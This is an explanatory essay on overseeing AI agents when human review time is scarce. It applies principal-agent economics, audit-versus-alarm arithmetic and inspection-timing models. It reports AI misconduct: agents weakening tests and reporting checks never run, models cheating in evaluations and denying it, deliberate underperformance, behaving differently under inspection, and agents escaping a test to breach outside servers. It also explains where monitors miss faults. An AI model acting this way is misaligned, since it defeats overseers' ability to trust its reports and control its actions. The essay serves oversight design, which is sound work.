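# Monitoring AI agents when human attention is limited

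## Why the work of AI agents cannot all be watched

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. It combines a language model with ordinary software that lets the model search files, run programs, edit documents, browse the web or send messages. The agent's principal is the person or organisation that delegates the work and answers for the result. Oversight is how the principal finds out whether the agent did the intended work and steps in if it did not.

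A person can oversee a chatbot that answers one question at a time mostly by reading its answers. An agent may take a hundred actions between one human instruction and the next, and an organisation may run many agents at once, but human attention does not grow with the number of actions. A principal's attention budget is the number of actions it can examine, or the hours it can spend on review, in a given period. Almost every practical question about overseeing agents is about how to allocate this budget.

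### What an agent does and what record it leaves

In its developer documentation, the AI company Anthropic describes a short session with its coding agent, Claude Code, that starts with a request to fix the failing tests for one file. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It opens the file and the tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and they all pass. It then reports in one sentence that the bug is fixed. This session involves five tool uses, but a larger job, such as restructuring a module, can involve dozens.

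Nearly all of this is recorded. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, as Anthropic explains in *How Claude Code works*, and it takes a snapshot of a file before changing it so that the user can undo the change. Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the developer can choose whether to receive that text. The record has gaps, and the snapshots cover only file changes, so they cannot reverse a change to a remote database. When an agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own working memory, it receives only the subagent's final response. Even with these gaps, few employers have such a detailed record of an employee's work.

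Reading it is harder. If the agent in the example had made the tests pass by weakening them, its one-sentence report would look the same, and only someone who opened the edit would know. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each human prompt led to an average of around ten actions, sometimes over 100, and 2,400 words of output. Reading that output would take ten minutes at an assumed 240 words a minute. The agent needs far less time to produce it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that the median turn, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasts around 45 seconds. The comparison is rough because the word count is a mean and the turn length is a median. By January 2026 the longest turns, about one in a thousand, ran past 45 minutes.

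### The principal-agent problem

Economists studied delegation long before people delegated work to software. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and gives the agent some decision-making authority. If both pursue their own interests, there is good reason to expect the agent will not always act in the principal's. Their paper concerns shareholders and managers, but they find the same problem in universities, cooperatives, government bureaus and at every level of management.

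Removing the divergence between the agent's decisions and the principal's interests costs money. Jensen and Meckling call the total cost of this divergence "agency costs" and divide it into monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Monitoring expenditure is what the principal spends to limit the agent's misconduct. Bonding expenditure is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not take certain harmful actions, or that the principal will be compensated if it does. Residual loss is the money value of the divergence that remains after both have spent sensibly.

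Another hour of monitoring is worth paying for only if it reduces the residual loss by more than the hour costs. Past some point it will not, so even a well-run arrangement normally leaves some bad work uncorrected.

Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" broadly, to include budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules. For an AI agent, that would include a spending cap or a list of forbidden commands. Such rules take some thought to write but then run automatically. Reviewing what the agent did is the part of monitoring that uses up people's limited attention.

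Bonding applies less well to AI agents, which have no savings to forfeit. The nearest equivalent may be an agent that stops to ask before going on. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not stop at the right moments. This kind of bond also takes some of the principal's attention, because somebody has to answer the questions.

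### What changes when the agent is an AI system

Many traditional management tools, such as bonuses and penalties, rely on people's motives. In *Governing AI Agents*, a legal analysis, Kolt (2025) argues that these tools often address the wrong problem when the agent is an AI system, because the agent frequently fails through lack of competence rather than disloyalty. For example, a bonus would not prevent an AI customer-service agent from misstating a company's policy in an unfamiliar case.

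*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) raises the possibility that designers could give AI agents objectives that leave no temptation to shirk, which would make monitoring for shirking unnecessary, but it also gives reasons not to count on this. A designer can no more write a complete objective than two parties can write a complete contract, and training leaves the resulting goals opaque, so a system may be very good at optimising without anyone being sure what it is optimising. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly suggests that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda but can still exploit loopholes in the objectives they receive, and it cites controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations. A principal therefore has to watch for both honest error and something closer to deceit, and the two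 may leave quite different traces.

Kolt notes that complete monitoring is rare even with human agents because it costs too much or requires the expertise that the principal hired the agent to supply. Both obstacles remain with AI agents, which may also work too fast and at too large a scale for any human supervisor to keep up.

A thousand employees make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, but a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Hadfield and Koh warn that such correlated errors do not cancel out. They cite as a precedent the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The similarity between copies does help the overseer somewhat, because a fault found in one is evidence about all the others.

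Economists use the term "hidden action" for cases where a principal cannot observe what an agent does. AI agents may differ from this textbook case most in their logs, which record much of what they do. The principal is free to read these logs but does not have the time.

### The arithmetic of attention

Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. Suppose a company runs 40 agents, each agent takes 150 actions an hour, and a competent reviewer needs 30 seconds to look at an action and decide whether it is acceptable. The agents produce 6,000 actions an hour. Reviewing them takes 180,000 seconds, which is 50 hours of work for every hour that passes. The company would need 50 reviewers, working without a break, to watch 40 agents. In general:

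reviewers needed = agents × actions per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

At 30 seconds per action, one reviewer can check 120 actions an hour, or 2% of the total. Even at 15 seconds per action, the company would still need 25 reviewers. Reviews probably take longer than 30 seconds, because that estimate assumes a reviewer can judge each action by itself, and the meaning of an edit often depends on what the agent read several steps earlier.

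In management theory, the limit is called span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. Tomašev and colleagues argue that somebody needs to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives no figure but thinks detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent and is not with hundreds.

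Usage data from agents that outside developers run on Anthropic's models show that humans were involved in some form in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. To explain the gap, Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may also come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

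### Continuous monitoring, inspection and alarms

A principal who cannot watch everything has to decide when to look. Tomašev and colleagues classify the monitoring of delegated tasks as continuous, periodic or event-triggered, and most oversight arrangements use one or more of these.

Under continuous monitoring, the principal follows the agent's work as it happens or approves every step. Claude Code's manual mode comes close, since the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. But users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so they may not still be paying attention when they answer.

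Inspection instead checks a sample of the agent's actions. In a random audit, the principal examines a randomly chosen share of actions, whether or not anything looks wrong. The lone reviewer in the example above could audit 2% of actions this way. A scheduled inspection happens at a set time, such as every Friday or at the end of each project, which makes it easier to organise but also easier for an agent to anticipate.

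Under alarm-triggered monitoring, the principal checks the agent's work only when prompted by a signal. The signal may come from a third party, such as a customer who complains, or from the agent when it stops to ask a question. Often it comes from an automated monitor, a program or AI model that scores the agent's actions and raises alarms. Passing an action or a record of work to a human for a decision is called escalation. Designs differ a good deal in the resources they require and the problems they miss.

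The word "continuous" causes some confusion because the continuous monitoring may be done by a machine. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings still had users approve each action by hand. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor in recent versions start in a mode where a classifier, a model that sorts actions into risky and acceptable, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. An engineer could fairly call this continuous monitoring, but the human's part is alarm-triggered because they look only when something prompts them to. An action that the classifier wrongly passes may therefore never reach a person unless the principal also audits some of what it lets through.

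### Counting an alarm's errors

An alarm can fail by missing a bad action or by flagging a harmless one. The table extends the invented example to an eight-hour day with 48,000 actions, 48 of them bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Harmless actions | 480 | 47,472 | 47,952 |
| Total | 516 | 47,484 | 48,000 |

The base rate, the share of all actions that are bad, is 48 in 48,000, or 0.1%. The true-positive rate, the share of bad actions that the alarm flags, is 36 of 48, or 75%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags, is 480 of 47,952, or 1%. Precision, the share of flagged actions that are bad, is 36 of 516, or 7%.

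That last number surprises people. The alarm is right about 99% of harmless actions, and yet about thirteen of every fourteen alarms are false. The reason is that harmless actions outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so a small percentage of them is still a large pile. With *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = *tb* ÷ (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

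If ten times as many actions were bad and the alarm's two rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 43%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate.

Even at 7% this alarm would be useful. It reduces the actions to review from 48,000 to 516, which one reviewer can check in a little over four hours. The 12 bad actions it missed are among those that nobody reviews.

### A single act, a repeated fault and gradual drift

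Whether 12 missed actions matter depends on what they are. Some failures are a single harmful act, as when an agent deletes a production database or emails a confidential file to a customer. There is only one chance to catch such an act, and discovering it afterwards may not help much. Irreversible actions like these seem to be rare. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of almost a million tool uses and estimated that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the invented company would have 384 irreversible actions a day, and one person could check them all if something could pick them out in advance.

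Repeated misbehaviour is the same fault occurring many times. For example, in one task out of twenty, an agent might report a check that it never ran. Each instance may be minor and the harm comes from their accumulation, but the principal gets many chances to notice. Copies of one model are especially prone to this, for the reason Hadfield and Koh give.

Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour away from what the principal approved, often through steps that each look acceptable. Foster describes how an agent can fail through a series of locally reasonable decisions, with no single faulty step. This can happen when a Claude Code session grows long and the software compresses the earlier conversation into a summary. Anthropic warns developers that detailed instructions from the beginning can get lost. An agent told at the start to leave certain files alone might begin editing them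 hours later without ever deciding to disobey. A reviewer who opened one of those edits without having read the original instructions would see competent work.

Detection delay is the time, or number of actions, between the start of a failure and its discovery. If an agent deletes a database, a delay of one minute may already be too long. If it repeats a fault, the damage grows roughly in proportion to the delay, so finding the fault in a day instead of a month prevents most of the damage. With drift, it can be hard even to tell when the failure began.

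## Watching, sampling and waiting for alarms compared

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The United States Congress has a similar problem because it delegates work to more government agencies than its members can follow. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways of overseeing an agency and argued that Congress sensibly prefers the less visible one. They disagreed with some scholars who saw how little direct checking members did and concluded that Congress neglected oversight.

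In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, looking for violations. In a "fire alarm" system, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain about an agency's decisions, then mostly waits for complaints. For an AI agent, a random audit or a scheduled inspection is a patrol, and continuous monitoring is a patrol without breaks. A fire alarm is alarm-triggered monitoring in which a third party supplies the signal.

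The argument for alarms is largely that other people do the watching. Cameron and Gordon (2021) stress in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that the boss is then notified while using few or none of its own resources. On patrol, Congress would spend most of its time on decisions that harmed nobody, whereas a complaint takes it straight to a decision that somebody objects to. Congress also tends to state its goals vaguely, so a member who read an agency's decision might not recognise a violation until someone complained. An agency that expects complaints may also behave better from the start, so Congress may still be in control even if it seldom looks.

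Waiting for alarms depends on somebody noticing the harm and reporting it. If a coding agent weakens a test to make it pass, no customer is hurt that day, and when the software fails months later, the customer will not know why. Cameron and Gordon describe a related bias that the economist Canice Prendergast analysed in 2003. Clients complain when an official wrongly denies them a benefit but not when the official wrongly grants one. A company whose AI agent handles refunds should likewise expect to hear about the refunds the agent wrongly refused but almost nothing about those it wrongly paid.

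Too many complaints can be as bad as too few. Cameron and Gordon also discuss appeals courts, where a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court to a ruling that departs from its doctrine. But a judge with extreme views may dissent over trivial departures, and the Supreme Court may learn to ignore that judge altogether. Congress supplements alarms with a great deal of oversight that no particular complaint prompted.

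### When a report teaches the principal something

Bawn (1994) points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that fire alarms, the groups that complain about an agency, are by definition affected by its decisions, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) worked out in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* when a principal can still learn from such reports.

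A principal can find out what an agent did in three ways. It can look directly, which takes time and gives up some of the benefit of delegating. It can ask the agent, which has the information but may not want to share it. Or it can ask a third party, who may have reasons to mislead.

Their model reduces the problem to one decision. An agent has proposed a change of policy, and the principal must accept it or keep the status quo without knowing exactly what the proposal would do. An informant who does know says the proposal is better or worse than the status quo, but may be lying. With probability *v*, an outside verifier then reveals the truth, and an informant who lied is penalized. The principal can also spend resources on investigating before deciding.

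Lupia and McCubbins find four conditions that help the principal learn from a message: a penalty for lying, an observable action that takes the sender effort or resources, preferences similar to the principal's, and some chance of verification. With a few extreme exceptions, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. Strengthening any of them never reduces what the principal learns, but if none is present, the principal learns nothing from the message. If looking directly also takes too much effort or too many resources, delegation amounts to abdication.

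With a penalty for lying, the principal can infer that the informant either told the truth or stood to gain enough from a lie to risk the penalty. This rules out lies over small stakes, but it does not prove that a message is true. The deterrent effect depends on the chance of catching a liar, times the chance of punishing one, times the size of the penalty, so a huge penalty that nobody ever applies is useless.

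Requiring effort or money works in a similar way. An agent that spends either to make a proposal must expect the change to be worth it. By the same reasoning, a customer who spends an hour documenting a complaint has probably lost more than one who clicks a thumbs-down button. Bawn notes that Congress can make complaining easier for groups it wants to help, but the easier it is to complain, the weaker each complaint is as evidence of serious harm.

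Bawn expects the winners and losers from a regulation to hold more extreme views than either Congress or the agency. Legislators usually know which side each group is on, which makes its bias easier to discount. Rivals can also help verify claims, since an informant has reason to be careful when an opponent is eager to expose errors. Cameron and Gordon similarly conclude that an election challenger's accusations can inform voters very well, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort.

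These conditions fit people better than they fit AI agents that report on themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks with rules about what is in scope, and uses an automated monitor to look for violations. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. When researchers asked the models about it afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been honest misunderstanding of the rules.

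It is unclear what penalty would matter to an AI agent, and a false report takes it no extra effort to write. Training may or may not have given it goals like the principal's. Of the four conditions, verification is the one the principal controls most directly. If the principal checks a random 2% of the agent's reports against its logs, the chance of verification, *v*, is 2%. Even if the agent never adjusts its reports because of the audit, the principal learns how far to trust them.

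### One day with 200 reviews

With an automated monitor, the principal can mostly ignore motives and count errors. Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of which are bad, and the principal can review 200. Assume for now that the bad actions occur at random through the day and that reviewers always recognise a bad action when they look at it.

A random audit covers 200 of the 10,000 actions, or 2%. On average, it finds 2% of the 10 bad actions, which is 0.2 a day, or one every five days.

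Continuous monitoring does no better on the same budget. The principal could review every action closely until the 200 reviews ran out, which would also cover 2% of actions and find 0.2 bad ones on average. At 30 seconds a review, the budget is 100 minutes, so a principal who instead glanced at all 10,000 actions would have 0.6 seconds for each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues more generally that blanket oversight looks equally thorough everywhere but reduces the scrutiny each case gets.

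An alarm with a 40% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 4 of the 10 bad actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so the principal has about 104 actions to review. Fewer than 4% of the flags are correct, and the alarm misses six bad actions. It still finds 20 times as many as the audit did, with about half the reviews. The principal can use the remaining 96 reviews for a random audit of the 9,896 actions the alarm didn't flag, which finds, on average, about 0.06 of the six missed bad actions a day.

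Even a weak alarm can find more failures per review than random sampling. The chance that a flagged action is a failure is the alarm's precision, and the chance that a randomly chosen action is a failure is the base rate. Precision is higher than the base rate whenever the alarm flags a larger share of bad actions than of harmless ones, meaning its true-positive rate is higher than its false-positive rate. Such an alarm may still flag too few bad actions to be much use.

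### What looking costs and what missing costs

Counting finds ignores what each one is worth. A simple model of the daily cost of oversight has four parts:

daily cost = *aR* + *wF* + *LM* + *kD*

Here *R* is the number of reviews and *a* is the cost of each. *F* is the number of false alarms, and *w* is the disruption each one causes beyond the review itself, for example by stopping an agent that was working properly. *M* is the number of bad actions that nobody finds, and *L* is the loss from each. *D* is the total delay, in hours, between the other bad actions and their discovery, and *k* is the loss per hour.

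The table sets a review at $1, ignores disruption and delay, and tries three values for the loss from an undetected failure.

| Design | Reviews | Bad actions found | Cost at $20 per failure | Cost at $500 | Cost at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $200 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Random audit | 200 | 0.2 | $396 | $5,100 | $49,200 |
| Alarm only | 104 | 4 | $224 | $3,104 | $30,104 |
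| Alarm, then audit | 200 | 4.06 | $319 | $3,171 | $29,909 |
| Review of everything | 10,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If a failure costs $20, reviewing nothing is cheapest. The alarm takes about 26 reviews to find one bad action, so at $1 per review it is worth using once a failure costs more than $26. Reviewing everything the alarm passed would take another 9,896 reviews and find 6 more bad actions, or one for every 1,649 reviews. The alarm alone is therefore cheapest when a failure costs between $26 and $1,649. Above $1,649, continuous monitoring of every action is cheapest if the principal can hire the reviewers and they stay alert, which is doubtful.

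Random audit is never the best option in this table. If failures are isolated, each audited action has the same small chance of revealing one, so auditing is worth its price either for every action or for none. In that case, auditing only 200 actions makes sense only when there is no alarm and the principal can't afford to review everything.

False alarms can change these thresholds substantially. If each false alarm costs $2 in stopped work plus $1 for review, the alarm is worth using only when a failure costs more than about $76.

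Delay makes any method that reviews yesterday's log less useful. Suppose a bad action costs $50 for every hour it goes uncorrected, up to $500. An alarm that brings a reviewer within 15 minutes saves nearly all of the $500. An audit that reaches the action 12 hours later saves nothing, although it still counts as a detection.

Two incidents at OpenAI show how quickly monitoring can raise an alert. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. In September, a model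 in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, which is faster than a daily audit could manage.

The replay is the weaker evidence because OpenAI expanded the monitors after the incident and then tested them on it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), in July the company had no monitors for this kind of misbehaviour running on the tests where the incident began, so no such monitor could have raised an alarm there.

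### Catching a fault that repeats

Random audit looks much better when the ten bad actions a day are one fault happening over and over. Let *q* be the share of actions that the principal audits. Each faulty action escapes the audit with probability 1 − *q*. If the selections are independent, *n* faulty actions all escape with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

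With *q* at 2% and *n* at 100, the chance that all 100 faulty actions escape the audit is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the audit has about an 87% chance of catching the fault. That chance is 2% with one faulty action and 18% with ten, which is one day's worth in the example. It passes 50% at 35 faulty actions and reaches 95% at 149, which takes about 15 days.

On average, the audit first catches the fault at the fiftieth faulty action, after five days. One find can be enough, because a principal who understands the fault can stop it everywhere. If each faulty action costs $20, the loss at which not looking at all came out best in the table, the fault has cost about $1,000 by the time the audit finds it, and five days of reviews have cost another $1,000. If nobody found the fault for 90 days, it would cost $18,000. The audit costs $200 a day whether or not there is anything to find, so it pays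 for itself if a fault like this turns up at least once in about 85 days.

If 100 copies of a model each make the same mistake once, the audit has the same 87% chance of catching at least one of the mistakes as it does when one agent makes all 100.

An alarm catches 40% of bad actions, compared with 2% for a random audit, but its misses are seldom independent. If they were, it would miss ten bad actions in a row less than 1% of the time. Suppose an agent reports a check that it never ran, and the alarm passes the report because it reads like an honest one. The alarm will probably pass the hundredth such report for the same reason, so its true-positive rate for this fault may be close to zero. A random audit selects actions regardless of what they look like, so it keeps its 2% chance even with faults that nobody imagined when they built the alarm.

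That protection shrinks when part of the review budget goes to the alarm. With only 96 reviews left for sampling, *q* falls to about 1%, and the chance of catching an invisible fault within 100 instances falls from 87% to 62%. But the principal also finds four bad actions a day of the kinds the alarm recognises. Which matters more depends on which kind of fault the principal fears, and a principal who doesn't know should probably keep both sampling and the alarm.

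An alarm is clearly better than an audit for catching a single disastrous act. An audit would have to cover half of all actions to have even odds of catching one, which is 5,000 reviews a day in the example. An alarm can do far better if somebody knows in advance what the act looks like, because they can write a rule for it, for example one that stops every command to delete a production database. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends an automatic policy for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible, high-impact or novel ones. But a single act of a kind that nobody foresaw will probably get past the alarm, and it has a 98% chance of getting past a 2% audit.

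The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault. If reviewers miss half of the faults they look at, the effective *q* is 1% and the 87% falls to 63%. With gradual drift they may miss far more. The selection also has to be random, so that an agent cannot anticipate it.

### How the base rate changes the comparison

So far, the number of bad actions in the example has been 10 a day. In the next table, that number varies while the alarm's two error rates stay the same.

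| Bad actions a day | Base rate | Actions flagged | Precision | Found by 200 random audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 104 | 3.8% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 139 | 29% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 490 | 82% | 20 |

In the first row, a reviewer would look at about 250 flagged actions for every real failure, and might well stop taking the alarm seriously before seeing the first failure. In the last row, most flags are right, but there are more of them than the principal can review. The principal hardly needs an alarm by then to know that something is wrong, since 200 random audits would find 20 bad actions on the first day.

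The number of false alarms also depends on volume. With 200 reviews for 10,000 actions, a false-positive rate of 2% would produce enough false alarms to use up every review. If the number of actions doubled and the number of reviews stayed the same, a rate of 1% would be enough.

The principal can therefore find fewer failures with a more sensitive alarm. Suppose the principal adjusts the alarm to catch 70% of bad actions, and its false-positive rate rises to 5%. The alarm flags 7 of the 10 bad actions and about 500 harmless ones. If the principal reviews 200 of these flags at random, it finds fewer than 3 bad actions on average, compared with 4 using the less sensitive alarm. The number of failures the principal finds therefore depends heavily on how designers set the alarm's threshold and whether they can rank its flags.

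*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this with a reviewer who also tires. It compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500. The second has the worse outcome because routine escalations use up the attention needed for the dangerous action. The result comes from a simulated reviewer, not people at work, but the budget arithmetic leads to the same conclusion even for a reviewer who never tires.

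A principal therefore needs to know roughly how often its agents misbehave, and that rate may depend heavily on which model it uses. On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models across 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The table gives some of the rates reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The last column shows what the example alarm's precision would be if it judged whole runs with the same error rates and models cheated at the listed rate.

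| Model | Cheating rate in 25 test scenarios | Precision of the example alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 24% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 63% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 98% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 99% |

The same alarm would be wrong about three times in four with one model and almost always right with another. These rates come from test scenarios, not deployment. A test of cheating has to include a chance to cheat, which much ordinary work may not offer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison in which models that were especially inclined to think about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in similar tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production, which suggests that the order of models in such a table is more reliable than the percentages.

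A principal also cannot infer the base rate from a model's capability. AISI found no clear trend in either direction and attributes the differences between models largely to how their developers trained them. To learn the base rate in its own work, the principal has to examine its own agents' actions, and those an alarm selects are a biased sample.

### Estimating what the alarm misses

An alarm's record shows how often its flags are correct. In the example, the principal sees 104 flags a day and learns that 4 are correct. Those numbers would be the same whether the alarm had missed 6 bad actions or 60. The alarm's true-positive rate depends on how many it missed, and counting those requires someone to check actions the alarm didn't flag.

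The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran into this limit when it searched past tests for cheating. Human reviewers validated each successful case that its tool reported, but NIST cautions that the figures measure what the tool detected, not how a model behaves overall. AISI also ran its monitor on cheating examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many the monitor missed. It still treats its counts as lower bounds. The examples include only cheating that people noticed, and a monitor may miss the same cases that people do.

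*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting known-bad outputs into the stream that human overseers review for approval and measuring how many they catch. This is a good check on whether people are paying attention, but it is similarly limited because somebody has to think of each failure before planting it.

A random sample of the unflagged actions avoids this problem. The estimate is simple:

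missed bad actions = (bad actions found in the sample ÷ actions sampled) × all unflagged actions

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitoring system that uses this kind of sampling. The first layer consists of lightweight classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still testing whether these classifiers catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next layer. That layer is another AI model, so the sample can reveal only what the second model recognises. This is much cheaper than human review, which is presumably why OpenAI can afford to sample 5%.

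A principal who relies on people will struggle to estimate how many bad actions the alarm misses, because bad actions are rare among unflagged ones. In the example, 96 audits a day find about 0.06 of them, so a month of 2,883 audits finds one or two. If it finds two, the formula gives an estimate of about 7 missed a day, close to the true figure of 6. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 25 missed a day, so the alarm's true-positive rate could be anywhere from 14% to 83%.

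Finding nothing is even easier to misread. If the alarm misses six bad actions every day, a month of these audits still has about a 17% chance of finding none of them. To rule out six a day with 95% confidence, the principal would need about 5,000 consecutive audits that found nothing, which would take seven to eight weeks at this rate. The agents would also have to behave the same way throughout, so if the company replaced the model during that time, the count would have to start again.

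## When to inspect an agent that may respond to inspection

Estimating failures from an audit assumes that agents fail at the same rate whether or not anyone is looking. This is often untrue of people. For example, a restaurant cleans its kitchen more carefully if an inspector might arrive that day. An AI agent may also behave differently when something in its instructions or surroundings suggests a check.

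If an agent responds to inspection, inspecting it serves two purposes. It informs the principal, who might learn that the agent has begun to skip tests and stop using it for that work. The prospect of an inspection can also give the agent a reason to behave. The principal learns little from a surprise check that finds nothing wrong, but the check may still be worth the hour if the agent behaved well because it knew one might come. A secret review of last month's logs can reveal a great deal, but it cannot have deterred the agent, which didn't know it would happen.

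Economists have modelled both jobs, mostly with regulators, companies and employees in mind. The models differ on whether inspections should be predictable, depending on what the principal wants from inspections and how the work can go wrong.

### Fixed dates or surprise visits

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator that inspects a firm whose quality is either high or low. From time to time a shock resets the firm's quality, and the more effort the firm is making at that moment, the more likely the new quality is high. Even a firm making full effort sometimes ends up with low quality. Quality stays the same between shocks, so neglect today can still affect it weeks later.

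The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. Each inspection costs the regulator a fixed amount and reveals the true quality to everyone. There are no fines, so the firm makes an effort only because it wants the next inspection to go well. The regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance and wants to keep the firm at full effort.

Suppose first that the firm needs no encouragement and the regulator only wants information. Fixed inspection dates are then best. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the quality, so inspecting again would teach it nothing. Its uncertainty then grows predictably until another inspection is worthwhile. Random inspections would sometimes come too early and sometimes too late.

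Now suppose the regulator has no use for the information and inspects only to motivate the firm. With fixed dates, the firm has a strong reason to make an effort just before an inspection and a weak one just after, because its quality may well change again before anyone looks. The regulator has to inspect often enough to motivate the firm even just after an inspection, which is more often than it needs to the rest of the time. If the chance of an inspection is the same every day, the firm's reason to make an effort doesn't weaken after an inspection.

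Varas and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold at every moment for full effort to be worth the firm's while:

E[*e*^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*)] ≥ *q*, where *q* = *k*(*r* + *λ*) ÷ *λ*

*T* is the time until the next inspection, *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, *λ* is the rate at which shocks arrive, and *k* is the cost of effort. E is the average over possible inspection dates. The left side is 1 when an inspection is immediate and falls towards 0 as the time until the next inspection grows.

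With invented values of 0.01 a day for *r*, 0.09 a day for *λ* and 0.45 for *k*, *q* is 0.5. If inspection dates are fixed, the condition is hardest to meet right after an inspection, and it holds then only if the next one comes within 6.9 days. If inspections are random, at a constant rate of *m* a day, the left side is *m* ÷ (*m* + 0.1), which reaches 0.5 when *m* is 0.1. Random inspections every ten days on average therefore keep the firm working just as hard as fixed ones every 6.9 days, with about 31% fewer inspections.

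When the regulator cares about both information and effort, the best policy may combine the two kinds of timing. The regulator waits for a fixed period after each inspection, then inspects with a substantial probability on a known date. If it doesn't inspect on that date, there is a constant daily chance of an inspection afterward. In the example, a three-day wait would end with a 35% chance of an inspection, followed by a rate of 0.1 a day, so inspections would come every 9.5 days on average.

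If the regulator values information at all, fixed inspection dates are better when inspections are cheap enough, and random dates are better when effort costs the firm enough. Real inspection schedules loosely fit this pattern. US aviation rules require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, while restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced. Varas and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which injury rates fell 9.4% at companies subject to random safety inspections, compared with uninspected companies. This is good evidence that inspections change behaviour, but it does not show that random inspections work better than scheduled ones.

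### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The advantage of surprise also depends on the kind of work. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) describes a result by Ball and Knoepfle (2023) that inspections on fixed dates motivate an agent best when it has to achieve a breakthrough (such as a start-up building a working product), and inspections on random dates do so when it has to avoid a breakdown (such as a bank trying not to default). In this setting, an inspection reveals whether the agent has shirked, and an agent that fails one loses the project.

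An inspection on a random date can deter shirking more than one on a fixed date with the same average. Suppose the agent's job is to maintain a system, and each day of neglect brings a 10% chance of a breakdown that ends the project. If the inspection is certain to come on day 10, a neglected project has only a 35% chance of lasting until the inspection, which the agent would then fail. If a coin flip instead sets the inspection for day 1 or day 19, the average date is still day 10, but that chance rises to 52%, because the early date raises it more than the late date lowers it. If the agent does its job, the principal pays for one inspection either way.

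Suppose instead that the job is to invent something. An agent that works has a 10% chance of finishing each day, and one that shirks never finishes. A shirker will still be there on day 19, so a fixed date deters shirking as well as the coin toss does. The fixed date also requires fewer inspections on average. A working agent has a 35% chance of still needing an inspection on day 10 with the fixed date, compared with a 52% chance of needing one with the coin toss.

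If inspections can miss past shirking, the principal has another reason to space them out, because a second inspection soon after the first would probably miss the same shirking. Inspecting on fixed dates then becomes best for some maintenance work too. If preventing breakdowns matters enough, the best policy is again a period without inspections followed by random ones.

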